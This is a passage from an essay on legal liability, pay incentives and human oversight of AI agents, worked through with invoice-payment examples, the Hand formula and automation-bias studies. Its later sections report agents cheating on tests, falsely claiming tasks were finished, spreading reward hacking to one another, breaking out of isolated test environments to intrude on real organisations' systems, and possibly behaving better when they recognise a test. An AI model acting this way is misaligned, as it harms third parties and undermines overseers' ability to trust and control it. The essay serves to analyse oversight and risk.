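| The clerk approved 300 payments in ten minutes without opening any | Usually, unless the workload left no alternative | Yes, if it set that workload or ignored the time stamps |
| The clerk dismissed a specific warning about the supplier | Usually | Perhaps not, though it may be vicariously liable |
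| The clerk read the invoice late in a long shift and missed a subtle forgery | Usually not | Yes, if it set unreasonable hours and allowed no breaks |
| The clerk had forgotten how to recognise the fraud after two years of relying on the agent | Usually not | Yes, if it relied on that skill without letting the clerk practise |

A firm can't easily say it didn't foresee the clerk's lapse, because psychologists have published research on such lapses for about 80 years. Vasquez chose to use her phone, and that was her own fault, but even without the phone, Uber should have expected that a driver alone in a car that mostly drove itself would sometimes stop paying attention. Punishing such lapses might make overseers try harder, but lack of effort is only part of the problem.

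Someone who lets a Dot do the shopping has no employer to schedule breaks or plant errors to test their attention. They have probably not read any of this research either, whereas OpenAI can hire people who have. If a household user approves a bad purchase after 50 harmless prompts, the design of the prompts deserves at least as much scrutiny as the user. The user would have less excuse if the prompt had clearly marked the payment as unusually large and irreversible.

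Even when a firm is plainly at fault for exhausting its clerk, a defrauded supplier may recover nothing in negligence. The supplier must usually show that the loss probably wouldn't have happened if the firm had taken care. Suppose tired clerks catch 30% of a type of forgery and rested clerks catch 45%. A rested clerk would probably still have missed the forgery, so the claim would fail on causation. The less people can catch, the more often such claims will fail, and the more a supplier would need one of the rules that allow compensation without proof of carelessness.

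## Whether liability and pay make overseers more careful

Liability is meant both to compensate victims and to make people more careful, since they expect to pay for their mistakes. Employers who offer bonuses for accuracy hope for the same effect. Neither liability nor bonuses can restore a clerk's attention at the end of a long shift. But people also miss errors because they spend their effort elsewhere, and they might check more carefully if money depended on it.

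### What people have to justify

For their 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put students in a simulated cockpit with an automatic aid that sometimes gave false instructions. Skitka reports in *Automation* that the students followed about four of the six false instructions on average, although they knew that the gauges contradicting the aid were always accurate. They also thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so too much faith in it can't be the whole explanation.

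In 2000 the three researchers reported a test of whether accountability would help. They held some students accountable for overall performance, and others for accuracy, speed, or how well they steered. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad instructions. Accountability for speed or steering had no such benefit. A firm that judges its clerk by how fast the queue empties is holding the clerk accountable for speed, which discourages checking.

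Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference to their performance in simulated flights. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students picked out targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

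These aids failed often. The one in Skitka's study was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events in just over an hour, so a student who expected to answer for mistakes had good reason to keep looking for them. The wholesale firm's clerk has much less reason to keep looking, because the agent makes only one error every five months.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people try less hard when their AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged the maths ability of 44 job applicants. The applications were based on an international survey that included a maths test, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had advice from one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had no AI. A fourth group had perfect advice, for comparison. Recruiters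 knew how accurate their AI was. On top of their hourly rate, they could earn up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed the AI's advice more often, and made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the worse AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that factored in recruiters' confidence, but not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Most of the difference came from experienced recruiters.

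In Dell'Acqua's results, both groups still did better than recruiters with no AI. This contradicts Ethan Mollick's claim, in a popular book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with the good AI did worse than those with none.

Every recruiter was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have kept them attentive, though Dell'Acqua thinks it might have. The bonus was small. If it rose steadily with accuracy across the 32 applications, each correct decision earned about 62 cents, which is less than a minute's pay at the recruiters' average rate. Because the AI was usually right, a recruiter who spent another minute checking its advice would usually have gained nothing.

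### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the general problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". The more reliable an AI system is, the more an employer has to pay to make checking it worthwhile.

The invoice example shows why. Suppose the agent gets a payment wrong with probability *p*. Each check takes time and effort that the clerk values at *c*, and catches an error with probability *q*. The firm can't see whether the clerk checks, so it pays the clerk a reward *R* for every payment that turns out to be correct.

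A clerk who approves everything unread earns the reward with probability 1 − *p*. A clerk who checks also earns it when the agent errs and the check catches the error, which adds *p* × *q*. Checking therefore raises the clerk's expected reward by *p* × *q* × *R*, and is worth the effort only if that is at least *c*. In other words:

*R* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *q*)

If a check costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, the reward has to be at least $62.50 per payment when the agent gets one in 50 wrong, and at least $6,250 when it gets one in 5,000 wrong. At the lower error rate, a firm with 1,000 payments a month would spend more than $6 million a month on rewards to get $1,000 worth of checking.

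No firm would do that, but a firm could design the bonus better by paying it only for months without a wrong payment. With the upgraded agent, the chance of such a month is 82% if the clerk checks nothing and 96% if the clerk checks everything, so a monthly bonus of about $7,000 would be enough. But if the agent improved to one error in 500,000, the bonus would have to exceed $600,000.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if payment depends only on whether answers are correct, the amount needed to make overseers careful grows without limit as errors become rarer. This includes bonuses for a perfect month and payments based on random spot checks or comparisons with colleagues' answers. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

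However, that general result shows only that pay must grow with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which roughly doubles as the error rate falls from one in 50 to one in 5,000. A well-designed payment scheme might therefore be affordable at realistic error rates. The proofs also assume that workers know the error rate and respond only to money, but many clerks care about doing the job well.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a rational firm might respond to the paradox by delaying adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system to keep its people engaged. In the invoice example, the last option would be a mistake. A clerk who caught 80% of the old agent's errors would still let through four wrong payments a month, while the upgraded agent makes only one every five months with nobody checking it.

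### Why fines have the same problem

A fine for missed errors has to be as large as a reward to change the clerk's behaviour, even though it looks cheaper because a careful clerk seldom has to pay it. Checking reduces the chance of a fine by *p* × *q*, so the fine has to be at least *c* / (*p* × *q*), or $6,250 with the upgraded agent.

Combining fines and rewards doesn't help much either. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add together. The clerk needs a total of $6,250 to depend on the answer, whether it comes from a fine, a reward or both.

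Even a careful clerk would miss one error in five and so have to pay a $6,250 fine about every 25 months. That averages $250 a month, which the firm would probably have to add to the clerk's wages to keep anyone in the job. The firm could afford this, but the clerk might not be able to afford the fine, which would have to rise to $625,000 if the agent improved to one error in 500,000.

Raising a fine beyond what someone can pay doesn't deter them any further. If the most anyone could collect from the clerk is $5,000, no fine will make checking worthwhile once the agent's errors are rarer than one in 4,000. Insurance would pay the victim but remove most of the clerk's reason to worry. Criminal penalties don't depend on savings, but judges are unlikely to jail a clerk for missing an invoice.

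Economists call this limit on what a worker can lose "limited liability". *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models firms that can't pay workers less than zero, when AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. Firms then have to pay more to get careful work, and some instead offer worse jobs that require less care. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a related effect in investment, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so it costs more to persuade the worker not to.

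Care may also disappear suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which a small change in a worker's or an AI system's ability can switch the worker from checking the AI's output to passing it on unread. The workers in this model are perfectly rational and have no bias towards machines. If the clerk faced a fine of $100, checking would be worthwhile until errors became rarer than one in 80. An upgrade that cut errors from one in 70 to one in 90 could therefore end the checks, and the firm might not notice for months.

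A firm that bears its own losses has a financial reason to want the clerk to check a $200,000 payment, because the check costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of $32. If the loss would otherwise fall on the firm's suppliers, making the firm liable to them gives it the same reason. But it is difficult to pass this incentive on to someone who earns a clerk's wages.

### Paying people to find planted errors

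Yin and colleagues propose tying the clerk's pay to errors that the firm has put there itself. They call these "sentinel tasks".

Suppose the firm plants one false invoice in every 20 and pays a bonus for each one the clerk catches. The clerk can't tell which invoices are planted without checking, so each invoice checked has a 5% chance of being planted. The bonus has to be at least $1 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $25, regardless of the agent's own error rate.

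The table shows the smallest sum that would make a $1 check worthwhile under each method, if the clerk catches 80% of errors.

| Agent's error rate | Reward for each correct payment | Fine for each missed error | Bonus for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $62.50 | $62.50 | $25 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $6,250 | $6,250 | $25 |
| 1 in 500,000 | $625,000 | $625,000 | $25 |

The bonuses would cost the firm about $1 per invoice on average, which is what the clerk's effort costs anyway.

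The method depends on planted errors looking like real ones. The firm can easily make them in bulk by altering the agent's correct output, or it can reuse mistakes that somebody has already found. Yin and colleagues think reused mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but a firm whose agent errs twice a year won't have many. A clerk may also get better at finding the frauds the firm thought of but no better at finding new ones. The method did well in tests on survey and protein data, but the workers in those tests were simulated and tried as hard as the theory predicted.

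Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, some of whom exploited the payment rules. Participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 blurry images. For each one, they could accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had worked out the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for working out the answer themselves when the AI wasn't confident.

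| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for own work on any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus for own work when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. Some participants admitted that they chose to "solve" an image when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on the images where people were better than the AI. It also made the work more tiring, and people finished fewer images.

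If a firm paid its clerk for disagreeing with the agent, or for appearing to think independently, the clerk would probably do more of both without catching many more errors. The bonus for catching planted errors is harder to game because the clerk has to find an actual error.

### How jurors judge people who overrule an AI

An overseer who worries about being sued has to guess what a jury would think. Legal scholars once feared that doctors would reject unusual advice from an AI in case a patient was harmed and sued. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors have more to fear from ignoring the advice than from following it.

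Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a scenario about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The ratings are easiest to understand when grouped by the dose the patient received.

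| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

In both rows, for the same dose and the same harm, doctors scored 1.22 points better when the AI had recommended the dose they gave. A doctor who had followed bad advice scored better than one who had rejected good advice.

The effect seems to have weakened since then. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The same comparison among Americans gave a difference of only 0.42 points. They also asked German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases. These doctors, too, thought it more reasonable to accept an AI's advice to give standard treatment than to reject it.

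Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied radiologists, whose work is closer to looking for an agent's mistakes. More than 1,300 people considered two hypothetical lawsuits, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that, in the brain case, 73% of participants sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed. The share was 56% when the radiologist had used no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, though the difference between those two figures could easily be chance. The chest case showed the same pattern.

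Jurors may have had a good reason for this. If software found the bleeding, the scan contained signs of it, which makes it more likely that a careful radiologist would have seen it. But an AI can find things no human could, and it can raise so many false alarms that a sensible radiologist learns to discount them. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time can't tell these situations apart.

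Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

None of these experiments compared a careful radiologist with a careless one. A follow-up study came closer, with 282 mock jurors and an AI that had correctly flagged bleeding. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty after looking at the scan once and finding nothing. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and still found nothing. The patient was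 no better off, so jurors were giving credit for how the radiologist had worked.

This is encouraging if the radiologist takes the second look carefully. But jurors could not tell how carefully the radiologist had looked, and a hospital could adopt a rushed second look mainly because it would help in court.

The verdicts reward some visible care, but they also reward agreeing with the machine. That is a bad incentive, because overseers are useful only when they disagree with the AI and are right. Suppose a clerk has a vague suspicion about an invoice. If the clerk blocks payment and the invoice is genuine, the supplier can point out that the agent was right. If the clerk approves the invoice and it is false, the clerk can say that the agent missed it too. Approving may therefore be safer for the clerk even when the suspicion justifies a phone call to check.

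That is an extrapolation from medicine, and real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together. A doctor who is confident the AI is wrong has a strong reason to overrule it, because a patient who isn't harmed has little to sue over. The danger of defensive deference is greatest when the overseer doubts the AI but isn't sure it is wrong.

### Judging overseers by effort or by results

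The threat of being sued for negligence fades as an agent's errors become rarer, just as the threat of a fine does. Negligence depends on whether people took reasonable care and not simply on whether they were right, but a court usually examines someone's care only after harm. A clerk who never opens an invoice will probably get away with it for months if the agent is good.

An employer can penalize skipped checks without waiting for harm. If the wholesale firm examines one approval in 20, chosen at random, for evidence that the clerk really checked it, and the examination always exposes a skipped check, a $20 deduction is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile. This is true however good the agent is because, as with planted errors, the firm decides how often the clerk's care will matter.

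The evidence of effort has to be hard to fake. A record that the clerk had an invoice open for 30 seconds is nearly useless once the clerk knows the firm checks it. A note of whom the clerk phoned and what that person said is better, because the firm can call the same person. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the people who "solved" images to collect a bonus were also producing evidence of effort.

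How the firm holds the clerk accountable also matters. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability is most likely to produce careful thought when people know about it before they form an opinion, don't know what answer their audience wants, and expect questions about how they decided. If the clerk's manager complains about every delayed payment, the clerk knows the manager wants payments approved, so accountability is less likely to make the clerk check them carefully.

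Results are still a fair measure when there are enough of them, as there can be with planted errors. A single real error missed this year is very weak evidence of how careful the clerk is, because even careful clerks miss some, and a careless clerk may have a clean record because no real errors came up. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to hold the clerk to making the required checks, acting on specific warnings and doing reasonably well on planted errors.

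Real errors are a much better measure of the firm's performance than of the clerk's, and a better measure still of the developer's, because its agent may make hundreds of them a month across all its customers. The developer can also afford to pay for the mistakes, so liability still deters it at error rates where a fine on the clerk would be useless.

Someone who lets a Dot buy the groceries already bears the loss from a bad purchase. If one $50 order in 5,000 goes wrong, checking every order saves an average of at most a cent per order, so a user who stops reading approval prompts for orders that small isn't being careless.

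## Whether a more competent agent leaves less risk to guard against

Skipping a check on a $50 grocery order is reasonable because so little can go wrong. American judges have had a formula for weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk since *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In January 1944 a tug's crew disturbed a barge's mooring lines in New York harbour. The barge broke loose, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call for help. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

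Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L. The formula is simplest to apply when the precaution would prevent the accident entirely. Most precautions only make an accident less likely or less costly, and a firm usually has others in place already. Economists therefore use a marginal form of the formula, in which a firm must take a precaution if it costs less than the further expected loss it would prevent.

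### The invoice example in numbers

Suppose the wholesale firm recovers most misdirected money, so the average error costs $200. Its agent makes 1,000 payments a month, and checking them all costs $1,000. At first the agent gets one payment in 50 wrong, so the expected loss is $4,000 a month. The clerk catches 80% of the errors, which saves $3,200. That is more than the checks cost, so the firm has a duty to make them.

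After the upgrades, the agent gets one payment in 5,000 wrong, and the expected loss is $40 a month. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so suppose the clerk now catches only 40% of them. The checks then save $16 a month. Even a perfect clerk would save only $40, so the firm can reasonably stop checking.

The firm then lets the agent pay large bills to new suppliers, where an error costs $100,000 and the expected loss is $20,000 a month. The clerk catches 40% of errors, so checking saves $8,000 a month and costs $1,000, and the firm again has a duty to check. Checking would break even if the clerk caught only one error in 20. At the 40% catch rate, it is worth its cost whenever an error costs more than $12,500.

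But the firm could do better by having its bank refuse any payment above $5,000 from the agent and having people make those payments instead, at an extra cost of $500 a month. If those people make no mistakes, the cap cuts the expected loss from $20,000 to $1,000. Checking every remaining payment would then save only $400, so the firm no longer has a duty to check them.

| Agent | Cost of an error | Expected monthly loss without checks | Monthly saving from $1,000 of checks |
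|---|---|---|---|
| One error in 50 | $200 | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| One error in 5,000 | $200 | $40 | $16 |
| One error in 5,000, with wider access | $100,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| One error in 5,000, with wider access and a cap | $5,000 | $1,000 | $400 |

The firm with wider access would pay $13,000 a month with checks alone, $1,500 with the cap alone, and $2,100 with both, including the cost of the precautions and the losses they don't prevent.

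The upgrade made errors 100 times rarer, but the firm's decision to widen access made each one 500 times as expensive, so the risk before any precautions is five times what it was with the old agent. Supporters of smaller duties are right about the upgraded agent as long as its errors cost $200, but supporters of larger duties are right once it can lose $100,000. The cap supports the case for replacing constant watching with limits, but only because caps work well for payments, and it is much harder to set a limit on what an agent may write in an email.

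Courts rarely calculate negligence this way. Juries mostly hear about what a sensible person would do, and Hand himself wrote in 1949 that the burden of taking care was the only part of his formula anyone could ever measure, and that often they couldn't measure even that.

### What the formula leaves out

A firm usually has only an estimate of its agent's error rate, though the table treats one error in 5,000 as known. Suppose the firm is 90% sure of that figure and thinks there is a 10% chance that a software update has returned the agent to one error in 50. It should then expect 2.18 errors a month instead of 0.2. If checking catches 40% of errors, it becomes worthwhile once an error costs about $1,150, instead of $12,500.

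In that position, the firm should probably check some payments just to find out which error rate is right. If the agent has gone back to one error in 50, a clerk who checks 200 payments and catches 80% of errors has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Checking them costs $200, and the benefit is mostly information, which a simple comparison of cost and prevented loss leaves out.

A firm can't always get this information from its own records. Htin suggests that insurers could help, because they see claims from many firms. A firm would then have a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. But insurers can only price the failures they know about.

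Public reports don't provide an error rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on websites such as GitHub. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks those users' agents completed without trouble. People are also more likely to post about serious failures, such as a deleted database, than about minor ones, such as a misspelt file name.

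Agents' own reports can also be wrong. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke misbehavior in agents that had email accounts and file access. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. One agent disabled its email program to protect a secret, but the secret remained accessible. A firm that counted only the errors its agent reported would have recorded this as a success.

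An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors come one at a time or all at once. An agent that gets one payment in 5,000 wrong might make a single error every five months, or it might make 50 errors on one day about every 21 years. The expected loss is the same. But if each error costs $100,000, the firm loses $5 million on that one day, and it might go bankrupt and leave its other suppliers unpaid. The right precaution also differs. Pausing the agent after three unusual payments in an hour would prevent almost no isolated errors, but it could prevent most of the 50 that happen on the same day.

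Failures are likely to bunch together when many copies of one agent share a fault, and agents that work together may also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On new problems, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A firm that tested one agent on its own could therefore badly underestimate how often a team of them would misbehave.

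The formula also handles irreversible harm poorly. It treats a one-in-5,000 chance of losing $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $20. That is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of payments and can absorb an occasional disaster, but not for a household that would lose its savings. Some losses are hard to express in dollars, such as strangers reading a medical record, which can't be undone the way a payment sometimes can.

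The formula also leaves out who bears the risk. The wholesale firm saves money by using the agent, and its suppliers get nothing for the risk they run. English courts have been more sympathetic to people in the suppliers' position. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball from a cricket ground hit a woman in the road outside. Players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in 30 years, so the House of Lords held that the club hadn't been negligent. But Lord Reid thought that the cost of precautions should be irrelevant if the risk to outsiders was substantial, and that a club that couldn't play without such a risk shouldn't play there at all. On that view, a firm that exposed its suppliers to a substantial risk couldn't defend itself by saying that checks were expensive.

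### Competence and reliability

An upgrade can improve an agent's competence, reliability or obedience to instructions without improving the other two. An invoice agent is competent if it can correctly pay a bill in three currencies. It is reliable if it pays the same bill correctly every time, even when the supplier writes the date differently. It obeys its instructions if it doesn't split a $9,000 bill in two to get under a $5,000 limit.

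In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks.

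One of the study's measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose half the invoices are foreign. One agent pays every domestic invoice correctly and gets every foreign one wrong, while another gets a random half of all invoices wrong. Both are 50% accurate, but the clerk can use the first agent safely by keeping foreign invoices away from it, and would have to check everything the second one did.

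None of the models was very consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Many models coped well with real technical faults but did worse when Rabanser and colleagues merely reworded the instructions.

Models have become better at estimating how often they are right overall, but not always at picking out the cases where they are wrong. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every payment and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk decide which payments to check. On the research tasks, models' ability to tell their successes from their failures hadn't noticeably improved, and some of the newest models were worse at it.

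The results for rule-breaking were better. In customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity. Serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem across all the models, which is a concern for a firm that wants an agent to pay its bills.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk much as Hand did, by multiplying the chance of a violation by its severity. But their scale weights a severe violation only four times as heavily as a minor one, while in the invoice example a $100,000 error costs 500 times as much as a $200 one. An agent's score could therefore improve while the expected loss in dollars rose. They do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

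They also argue that an agent should be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it shouldn't work alone. By that standard, greater competence alone doesn't justify removing the reviewer.

The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which several releases have since overtaken. The study also used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do. Later models may be more reliable, but a firm would need to measure their reliability instead of inferring it from higher accuracy.

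### Do agents stay within their instructions?

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat. In one of its tests, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The cheating benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

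| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough that a firm's choice of model matters a great deal, but they are less precise than they look. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be better than Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

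Even 0.8% is one run in 125. A firm's invoice agent would probably cheat less often, since the scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than most invoices do. Resisting attackers is a separate matter, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions.

These results don't mean that competence itself makes agents behave well. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined, and more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less. It concluded that the particular training a model receives matters a lot. All its tests were cybersecurity tasks that involved breaking into simulated systems, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat in an accounts department.

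Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks each, with three versions of the instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more.

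The calculation therefore favours the $5,000 cap only if the bank enforces it. If the cap were just a sentence in the agent's instructions, an agent that ignored it could still lose $100,000, and the firm would have been wrong to stop the checks.

### What went wrong in 2026

Several of the year's most serious incidents happened during safety tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards used in its public models, which is normal in such tests.

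Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The people who configured the tests were responsible for the connection, and Anthropic was responsible for the models and for running them without safeguards. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no say in these decisions.

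The failures were very rare. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That failure rate is lower than the upgraded invoice agent's, but three organisations still had intruders in their systems. The first review also missed a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

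A separate test had a much higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they involve different models and tasks, and many of the 141,006 runs may never have reached the internet. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat a failure rate as a fixed property of a model, since an agent can have an excellent record if it has never had the opportunity to do harm.

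OpenAI's agents also caused harm outside their tests. According to Faisal, agents taking a cybersecurity test in July left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An overseer who assumed that each agent would fail independently would have badly misjudged the risk.

Victims can also go a long time without knowing about an intrusion. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find the records of it until August. Unless the affected organisation had noticed the intrusion itself, it had no reason to take precautions for more than six months.

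On a narrow reading of the Hand formula, an intrusion likely to do little damage justifies only low-burden precautions. Lord Reid's approach could require more if the risk was substantial, because the organisation hadn't chosen the agent and couldn't set limits on it.

### Fewer failures and worse ones

There is good evidence that newer models misbehave less on some tests. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models broke fewer rules. Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved.

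XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of that last improvement reflects better training and how much reflects the models recognising that they were in a test. As with the butcher's driver, good behaviour is weaker evidence if it depends on noticing an inspection.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell from published scores whether a company has made its model safer or trained it to do well on the benchmarks. She also thinks nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

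AISI argues that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same, because a more capable model may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. If the improvement is real, the lower rate can offset only some of that growth. If a firm replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 and changes nothing else, it can reasonably expect less harm from cheating. If it also gives the new model access to accounts where each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm nearly triples. Given the margin of error for Opus 5.5, the true change could be anything from a small decrease to a more than fivefold increase.

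That calculation uses the cheating rate from a test, and a firm's own rate may be very different. But any firm can make the same comparison by asking how much rarer failures have become and how much more damage each one could do. If it can't say with any confidence how much rarer they are, it has a good reason not to let the potential damage grow.

The largest risks are the hardest to judge in this way, because calculating a rate would require observing many catastrophes. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, which estimates how long a task agents can complete, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe,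 and less because of the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR states that the company made no redactions and that the review's conclusions didn't change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

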